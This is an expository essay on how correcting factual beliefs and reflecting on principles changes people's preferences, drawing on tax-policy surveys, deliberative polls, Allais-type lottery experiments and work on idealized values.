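Experiments avoid the problem of hidden differences by choosing at random who receives a fact. Gilens also ran such experiments and found that facts about the crime rate and the size of the foreign aid budget changed people's political judgements. The effect was largest among people who already knew a lot about politics. General political knowledge may therefore help people use a new fact, but it is not a substitute for knowing that fact.

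Some facts have much larger effects than others. *Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues told Americans that only about one in 1,000 households pays the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances. Many people think the share is far higher, and learning the true figure more than doubled support for the tax. Information about the extent of inequality made people more concerned about it but barely changed their views on most other policies, partly because it also reduced their trust in government.

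A small average effect can therefore mean several things. If a correction can change preferences in only one direction, then roughly:

change in support = share who were wrong × share of them who accept the correction × share of those whose preference depends on it

If 60% of people are wrong about a fact, half of them accept the correction, and 30% of those change their minds about a policy, support will change by 9 points. Only the 30% shows how far preferences depend on the belief. Researchers who measure only the 9-point change may attribute to people's values what is actually a failure to convince them of the fact. Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, as the dispute over the Bush tax cuts suggests.

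Explaining how a policy works can increase support for it more than describing the problem it is meant to solve. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Stantcheva and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries for a 2025 paper on climate policy. Information about the effects of climate change did little to increase support for the policies, but explaining how they worked and who could benefit increased support substantially in many countries. This makes sense if people already wanted to limit climate change but doubted that a carbon tax would help, or feared that it would hurt poor families. In a means-ends network, the explanation corrects the link between the policy and something they already want.

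The information also has to be specific enough to use. In an American experiment on policies with conflicting goals, telling people in general terms that they would have to make trade-offs had no effect by itself. When people received specific, credible information about the conflict and ways to resolve it, most made trade-offs, and their level of education no longer made a difference.

### Beliefs about taxes and views about fairness

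To find out which beliefs and values lie behind people's views on tax, Stantcheva surveyed about 2,800 Americans about income tax and almost 2,400 about the estate tax. She asked them separately what taxes do to the economy, who gains and loses, what is fair, and whether they trusted the government.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about nearly all of this. For example, 60% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats thought cutting taxes on the wealthy and on corporations would narrow income gaps more than raising those taxes would. On fairness, 55% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats thought high earners were entitled to keep a very large share of their income, even if that left less money to help poorer families.

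To find out how much each factor contributes to the difference in policy views, Stantcheva used a method called a Gelbach decomposition. For each factor:

part of the gap explained = difference between the parties on the factor × how strongly the factor goes with support, holding the other factors fixed

Suppose the parties are 1 point apart in their support for progressive taxes. If Republicans score 0.5 lower on trust in government, and each point of trust goes with 0.4 more support, then trust explains 0.2, or 20% of the gap. The actual results, leaving out some smaller factors, were:

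| Why Republicans support the tax less | Share of income tax gap | Share of estate tax gap |
|---|---|---|
| They trust the government less | 23% | About 20% |
| They don't see inequality as a serious problem | 21% | 12% |
| They think high earners are entitled to their income | 21% | – |
| They think it is unfair to tax parents' estates | – | 27% |
| They think parents should be free to pass on wealth, even if children start out unequal | – | 14% |
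| They think tax cuts at the top benefit everyone | 8% | – |
| They think higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% | 4% |
| Unexplained | 18% | 19% |

The parties disagree about whether tax cuts for top earners reduce income inequality about as much as they disagree about what high earners are entitled to, but views about entitlement explain much more of the partisan difference in support for income tax. Stantcheva concludes that the parties disagree about tax mainly because of their views on fairness and government, and much less because of their views on how taxes affect the economy.

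The division between beliefs and values is less clear than the table makes it look. Someone may distrust the government because she believes it wastes money, which is a factual matter, or because she thinks it should do less. Similarly, whether people consider inequality a serious problem depends on both how much inequality they think there is and how much they mind it. For income tax, the two economic beliefs explain 15% of the gap and views about entitlement explain 21%. The two mixed factors, trust in government and concern about inequality, explain another 44%, so beliefs could explain from 15% to 59% of the gap, even before counting the unexplained part.

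A factor can also influence everyone's preference without explaining any of the gap between the parties. If both parties were equally sure that rich people would evade a higher tax, that belief wouldn't explain why they differ, even if correcting it would change many minds. People may also adopt economic beliefs to justify a policy they already favour, or give a survey the answer that suits their party. Stantcheva warns that we can't infer causes from the figures.

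She therefore showed some respondents short videos, assigned at random. One covered inequality and redistribution, another the economic costs of taxes, and a third combined the two and presented the choice as a trade-off.

| Video | Increase in support for progressive income taxes | Increase in support for the estate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 23% of the gap between the parties | About 30% of the gap |
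| Economic costs | No significant change | No significant change |
| Both | 18% of the gap | About 30% of the gap |

The video about economic costs did change beliefs. Without it, 50% of respondents thought that a higher estate tax would make wealthy people work less. The video raised that share by 26 points, and the share who thought wealthy people would save less by 22 points. If many people's support for the tax had depended on these beliefs, support should have fallen.

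Other explanations are possible, though. People can think that the rich would work less without thinking that the economy would suffer much, and only 28% of those who saw no video thought that a higher estate tax would hurt economic activity. The estate tax video also mentioned possible benefits, such as heirs working more because they inherit less. The income tax video mentioned no such benefits, and it strengthened the belief that taxing high incomes hurts the economy, but it didn't estimate how large the harm would be. Viewers might have reacted differently to evidence of a large loss.

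The redistribution video also tests more than values. Viewers of the income tax version learned how much the top 1% earn and how progressive taxes reduce inequality, and they heard that a dollar generally matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Those who changed their minds may have learned a fact, understood a mechanism or accepted a moral argument, and the experiment can't separate the three.

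### Asking people to explain how a policy works

People often think they understand how everyday objects such as zips and toilets work until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested whether the same illusion supports strong political opinions. They asked Americans how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how strongly they supported or opposed them. Participants then explained, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects, and rated their understanding and their position again.

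After trying to explain the policies, participants said they understood them less well, and their positions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their positions didn't have the same moderating effect. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported the "striking implication" that making people aware of their ignorance could be enough to moderate strong opinions.

Later researchers couldn't reproduce the main result. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) published their plans in advance, then repeated one of the original experiments twice, with 306 and 405 people, and another once, with 343. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but there were no statistically significant key effects on how extreme their positions were or how much they favoured their own party. FORRT's replication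 database entry, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023), in which people who had explained their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

The illusion therefore seems real, but there is little reason to think that exposing it makes people more moderate. A voter may support cap-and-trade because she trusts environmental scientists, and finding that she can't explain the system gives her no reason to trust them less. The task can show people that they don't know how a policy works, but it doesn't give them any correct information, and they might still change their minds if someone did.

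### Students who thought block coding wasn't real

Mistaken beliefs can affect more personal preferences, such as what a student wants to learn. *Starting From Scratch Again and Again* (Tran, Fasiang and colleagues, 2026) examines why high school students look down on block-based coding. In tools such as Scratch, students build programs by snapping blocks together instead of typing, but the underlying logic is the same.

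*Why Do High Schoolers See Block-Based Coding as "Not Real"?* (Northwestern University, 2026) identified three common misconceptions in interviews with 17 students. Students thought that computer science was about collecting as many programming languages as possible and that blocks were for little children. When a lesson was limited or frustrating, they blamed the blocks rather than the lesson's design.

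The third misconception is a mistake about causes, much like the one Ron made from accurate hospital records. A student may be right that all her lessons with blocks were dull, but wrong about why. A demanding project with blocks would test her explanation. In a separate classroom comparison, students who learned with blocks for five weeks scored higher and reported more interest than students who learned the same material in text, but the benefits didn't carry over to later work in a professional language.

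The researchers found that students' beliefs could change when they saw evidence against them, such as professional mobile apps made with blocks. Kanwal and Tran, who both worked on the study, cite this as evidence that correcting inaccurate beliefs changes what students want to learn. This is plausible, but 17 interviews can't show how often it happens or how long it lasts. Some students may also dislike blocks for reasons that no app would change. A boy who cares that his friends will laugh at him for using Scratch could accept that blocks are real programming and still prefer to type.

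### A weekend of briefings and discussion

A deliberative poll gives people much more information than a short video does. The organisers survey a representative sample, then bring the participants together to read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Afterwards they survey them again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, and his colleagues held one near Dallas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but didn't attend.

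Some opinions changed a lot. Before the event, 79% of the Republicans who took part thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live and work in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats became less supportive of some ambitious spending proposals. The control group changed much less, so the news or answering the survey twice can't explain most of the shift.

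The control group can't show which part of the weekend changed participants' minds, because its members didn't attend. A Republican participant may have learned from the briefing how few legal routes were open to immigrants. He may also have met an immigrant he liked, wanted to seem reasonable to his group, or noticed that other Republicans were less strict than he had assumed. Only learning about the legal routes clearly corrects a belief about the policy. Even if the people who learned most had also changed their minds most, they might also have been the most active in the discussions.

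### What would settle how much of a preference is belief

Expected-utility theory multiplies beliefs by values, so a preference generally can't be split into percentages, such as 30% belief and 70% values, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a share from its width and a share from its height. If Ron didn't care about recovering, no fact about cure rates would affect his choice. If he thought both drugs worked equally well, caring more about recovery wouldn't give him a reason to choose one over the other.

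It makes sense to ask how much a person's preference would change if they corrected a particular belief. To find out, researchers would need to measure both the belief and the preference, correct the belief for a random half of the people who hold it, and check that those people accepted the correction. They should measure both again some weeks later, when any wish to please the researchers has probably faded. They would also need to check that nothing else relevant had changed, since the information about inequality affected trust in government too.

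Separating facts from social influence would take four randomly chosen groups. Suppose a proposal gains the following support in each, again with invented figures:

| | No discussion | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0 points | 6 points |
| Briefing | 8 points | 18 points |

The briefing alone adds 8 points and the discussion alone adds 6. Together they add 18, which is 4 more than the sum, perhaps because discussion helps people understand the briefing. But people also tell each other facts when they talk, so the researchers would have to test what each group had learned before attributing the 6 points to social influence.

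A preference that survives a factual correction may still rest on another factual belief rather than on values. A man who still opposes the estate tax after learning that one household in 1,000 pays it may think it wrong to tax what parents have saved for their children. Or he may believe that the tax forces most family farms to close, a belief nobody has asked him about yet.

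## What reflection does to people's choices and principles

A person can understand all her options and still make a choice that conflicts with a principle she accepts, and more facts may not resolve the conflict. She can change the choice, give up the principle or live with the conflict. If considered preferences have authority, it matters which of these she would do on reflection, and whether she would do the same however she reflected. Most experiments on this use lotteries, because the principles for choosing between lotteries are exact enough for anyone to check whether a choice violates one.

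### Savage's second thoughts

In May 1952 Leonard Savage presented the axioms of his theory at a conference in Paris. Over lunch, Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) examines how Savage then came to think that he had made a mistake.

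Savage imagined that one of 100 numbered tickets would decide the prize. His gambles had much larger prizes, but the same method works for the version of Allais's example with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500:

| | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, riskier option | $2,500 | Nothing | $2,400 |
| Second choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | Nothing |
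| Second choice, riskier option | $2,500 | Nothing | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they seem to give her no reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so independence requires the same answer to both. Savage, like many people, had taken the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

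After thinking about the tickets, Savage preferred the safer option in the second choice as well. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Someone who takes the riskier option in the first choice and draws ticket 34 has given up a certain $2,400. In the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway. On this view the last column does matter, because it determines whether the safer option is a sure thing.

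Dietrich and colleagues point out that an inconsistency doesn't show which preference to correct. Someone whose preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector, could remove it by changing any one of the three. Savage could have satisfied his axiom by switching to the riskier option in the first choice. He changed his mind because he looked at the gambles in a new way and found that he preferred something else, not because he argued that rational people obey the axiom. Another person might look at the same tickets, follow every step of his reasoning and still want the sure thing.

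For this reason, Dietrich and colleagues don't think Savage's example supports economists who correct other people's choices. Savage called his original answer an error because he had reasoned his way to a different one. An economist who wants to correct someone else's choice has to find the error without that person having done the reasoning.

In the economist Itzhak Gilboa's view, a person's behaviour is rational for her if she doesn't want to change it after someone has explained how it conflicts with the theory. Researchers can test whether she wants to change it, and the answer can differ from one person to the next.

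### People who read the opposing argument

Paul Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky ran such a test in 1974. Their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's two choices. Those who had broken the axiom then read Savage's argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and no money was at stake.

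Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people in Germany, who chose between lotteries for real money. Of these, 87 followed the axiom before reading anything, and 86 followed it afterwards.

Many people switched in each direction, which the totals don't show. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it to follow the axiom. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 33 stopped following it, and 31 of them adopted the pattern he defended, taking the safer option first and the riskier one second. Those who broke the axiom at the start were split fairly evenly between this pattern and its reverse. By the end, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse.

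Reflection made the violations more systematic but no less common. The reverse pattern, which nobody had defended, became rarer, so some of the earlier choices that fit it were probably slips. The people who adopted Allais's pattern after reading about it are harder to dismiss as careless.

The people who changed their answers may have been too easily persuaded. Everyone read only the argument against their own answers, and some may have changed them because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. If that were the whole explanation, the two arguments should have worked about equally well, but 53% of those who read Savage's argument accepted it, compared with 36% for Allais's. This difference isn't conclusive, because people who broke the axiom at first may have been less sure of their answers.

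### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

A subject who rejects an experimenter's argument may never have accepted the principle behind it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) therefore had subjects commit to principles first, so that any later conflict would be between two of the subjects' own decisions. Their 110 subjects were mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

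Subjects were shown each axiom as a rule, in a diagram where coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule determine a choice for them or make it themselves. Suppose a subject selected transitivity and the experimenters later paid her for that decision. She would choose between lotteries A and B, and between B and C. If she chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically get A rather than C. If she hadn't selected transitivity, she would choose between A and C herself. Subjects therefore had a reason to select only the rules they wanted to follow.

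Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who chooses A over B and B over C. If subjects were selecting rules to please the experimenters or to save effort, they should have selected many of these opposites too.

| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Selected its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Take A over B if, for every amount, A gives a better chance of winning more than that | 90% | 9% |
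| Consistency | Make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 85% | 5% |
| Transitivity | If you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 12% |
| Independence | If you take A over B, still do so when both have the same chance of turning into C | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, don't change your choice when another part replaces it in both | 82% | 15% |

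Overall, subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, most of which came from earlier studies where people had often broken the axioms. Subjects who had selected an axiom to follow were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, while those who hadn't selected it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

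In the last stage, subjects saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that conflicted with it, with an explanation of what they would have chosen under the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions could affect their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
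| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. When subjects resolved a conflict in favor of either the rule or their choices, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time. When the rule was the opposite of an axiom, they sided with it only 36% of the time.

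Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies for her choices. By this definition, they count the 47% as mistaken choices and the 13% as mistaken selections of an axiom. They don't conclude that violations are mistakes in general.

The conflicts that subjects left alone are harder to interpret. Some subjects may have left them because they were tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, an increase that could be due to chance. But in another version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves and so selected more rules, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Other subjects may have seen nothing to resolve, since someone can believe in honesty and tell a white lie without wanting to give up the belief or take back the lie.

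A follow-up with 500 people online gives less support to the idea that reflection favours the axioms. It covered only independence, which 75% selected, while 25% selected its opposite, a rule designed to be unattractive. When people who had selected independence made choices that conflicted with it, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the axiom 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. People therefore changed their choices to fit the rule they had selected about equally often in both cases.

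These people also took a test made up of questions with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to measure how readily people reconsider their first answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. If careful thought led people to side with the axiom, the better scorers should have done so more often.

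### Two checks on the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had counted every conflict separately, so dominance accounted for 194 of the 468, and subjects with more conflicts had more weight. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of each rule's violations that each person corrected. Overall, people still corrected a larger share of violations of the axioms than of their opposites. But when they analysed each axiom separately, the difference was significant for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

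This doesn't mean that people stood by their violations of the other four. Subjects corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, the highest rate in the table. But the comparison depends on subjects who selected an opposite and then broke it, which happened only seven times for consistency and eight for branch independence. The finding is more secure for independence, because the larger online study also found no difference.

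Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. People who had selected the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for people who had selected and broken its opposite. This result confirms the effect, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study, and most violations remained. Many participants may not have understood the rules, since 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, which means at least 29% selected both.

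A German experiment seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report that roughly 70% of axiom violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but left out the opposite axioms, whose inclusion in the earlier study may have made the real ones look better by comparison. They also let subjects revise every relevant choice, not only those that conflicted with a rule the subject had selected. Their lotteries gave people a possible reason to break the axioms, such as avoiding regret.

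Herweg and colleagues had 948 records, one for each of 237 subjects' decisions about each of four axioms. The 70% isn't a share of all the violations.

| What the person did | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never broke the axiom | 561 | 59% |
| Broke it at first, and at the end still broke it and didn't select it | 167 | 18% |
| Broke it at first, but at the end followed it and selected it | 73 | 8% |
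| Anything else | 147 | 16% |

Herweg and colleagues call the second group intentional and the third mistakes. The 70% is 167 of the 240 records in those two groups.

The definition also makes it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A subject who didn't select an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without thinking would count as having broken it intentionally. To count as having made a mistake, she would have to go back and change her choices. Herweg and colleagues considered whether tiredness could explain their result. In 29% of the intentional cases, the person had changed their mind about the axiom by the end, so those people at least were paying attention. The other 71% hadn't changed their minds, so this check can't rule out tiredness for them.

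The result also depends on whether the count includes people who never selected the axiom in the first place.

| Share of clear cases that were intentional | Everyone | Only people who selected the axiom at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg and colleagues (2024) said that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach. The 2026 version reports this large shift towards mistakes.

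The first column is useful for judging whether everyone accepts these axioms, because it includes people who reject an axiom from the start. Those people don't face a conflict between a principle and a choice, so the second column is more useful for studying how people resolve one. Among people who did face that conflict, most treated their violations of dominance as mistakes. For the other three axioms, the numbers on the two sides were too close to show which response was more common.

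### Axioms that people reject and axioms they can't apply

People might leave a violation uncorrected because they don't find the axiom convincing or because they can't see how it applies. Bayle and colleagues favour the second explanation for several of the axioms. Subjects most often left conflicts unresolved when they involved dominance, independence or branch independence. These three axioms all involve lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, which are hard to think about.

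Dominance fits this explanation well. It was the most popular axiom, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a worse chance of more money. Yet subjects left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Herweg and colleagues found that how people see the lotteries makes a great difference. One of their pairs was:

| | €30 | €9 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 20% | 42% | 38% |
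| Lottery 2 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Lottery 1 is clearly better in this form, and none of the 112 people who saw plain lists of prizes and chances violated dominance. The other 237 saw which winning numbers led to which prize in each lottery, and 52% of them violated dominance at least once.

The plain lists also removed a possible reason for choosing Lottery 2. On some numbers, Lottery 2 paid €30 and Lottery 1 paid nothing, so a person who could see this might have chosen Lottery 2 so as not to regret missing out on €30. But most people who had selected dominance and then made a clear decision either way corrected their choices, so the main problem was probably that they hadn't noticed which lottery was better.

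Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Allais's choices. In the usual wording, a person has to see that a guaranteed $2,400 is the same as three groups of tickets that each pay $2,400, and Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996), in *Violations of Branch Independence in Choices between Gambles*, warn that such choices aren't a pure test of Savage's axiom. But Humphrey and Kruse's subjects read an argument about the choices they had just made, and over a third of those who had followed the axiom then abandoned it. Some may have misunderstood, but the simplest explanation is that they thought Allais's reason was a good one.

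The lotteries also affect how often people correct their choices. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others. Anyone who broke transitivity there had probably not been paying attention and could easily see the mistake afterwards. When the options are closer, a person may keep changing her mind because she has no settled preference, as Thoma argues about people choosing a flat.

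Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people, before they revise anything, which choice the axiom requires. Someone who answers correctly and keeps her original choice disagrees with the axiom. If she answers incorrectly, her choice doesn't show disagreement, because she doesn't yet understand what the axiom requires.

### When giving reasons makes people choose worse

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's revised decisions match their preferences better than their original decisions do, because people have more information when they revise. This assumption is reasonable when what they learn is that two of their choices conflict. But reflection can draw people's attention away from what they care about.

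In a 1991 experiment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler propose that people name features that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then change their ratings to match.

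A 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others judged people's choices by how they felt about them later. This is a better standard than agreement with experts about jam, because people can disagree with experts without being wrong about their own preferences. Students picked a poster to take home, either a print of a famous painting or a humorous picture. About a third of those who had first explained their likes and dislikes took a humorous poster, compared with one in twenty of the others. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

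Both experiments were small, and later work on related ideas has had mixed results. In 2009 Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis found that people who deliberated were less consistent in their judgements than people who didn't. Dijksterhuis had also argued that people choose better among complicated options after being distracted than after thinking carefully, but a 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues, with 399 participants, found no such advantage.

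The harm from reflection probably depends on what people reflect on. A person comparing two lotteries can write down everything that matters, because a lottery consists only of prizes and their probabilities. But much of what makes a poster pleasant to live with is hard to describe. The problem is therefore more serious for methods that ask people to put their values into words, such as the chatbot interviews that produced values cards, than for Savage's table of tickets.

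### Different orders of reflection

Principles are better at correcting people's choices if they don't depend on which choices people considered first. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers' principles depend on this order. In one of their cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. Most people think pushing the man is worse.

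Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad. The order also influenced whether they later accepted the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. They apparently adjusted the principle to fit the judgements they had just made.

In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it were just as susceptible.

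Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects always selected rules before choosing lotteries, and they might have selected different rules if they had chosen the lotteries first. Each lottery experiment also took place in a single sitting, so none could test whether people would stand by their revisions a month later.

Even if people's revisions last, inferring their true preferences from them requires a further claim, such as the view that true preferences are the ones a person endorses. The experiments measure how often people revise a choice to fit a principle, which is useful to anyone advising a particular person. When a subject corrects her choice after seeing that it conflicts with an axiom, an adviser can help her follow the axiom next time without imposing a standard on her. But her acceptance of the axiom doesn't prove that it should take precedence over her original choice. The adviser can't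 appeal to the subject's considered view if she understands the axiom and keeps her choice, and most people's agreement with the axiom is no reason to overrule her.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2021 essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values" that this further claim faces a problem if a person could reflect in several equally good ways and reach different conclusions. Suppose Elena has never thought about Allais's choices. If she reads Savage's argument first, she decides that the appeal of a sure thing is a temptation to resist. If she reads Allais's first, she decides that Savage's table leaves out something important. Either way, she then reads the other argument, understands it and isn't persuaded. The question of what Elena would prefer on reflection would then have two answers, neither of which rests on an error.

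She could ask which reading order she would choose after careful thought, but that answer could also depend on where she started. Carlsmith concludes that people can't always leave such questions to an idealised version of themselves, and sometimes have to decide what to value.

A defender of considered preferences can reply that many conflicts aren't like this. Ron would end up wanting drug A whichever order he learned the cure rates in, and most people would probably correct a violation of dominance once they saw it clearly. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same preference, the person has good reason to treat it as her own. It is hard to tell when this happens, because nobody can read both arguments for the first time in both orders. Researchers would have to give the arguments to similar people in different orders and see whether they made the same choices.
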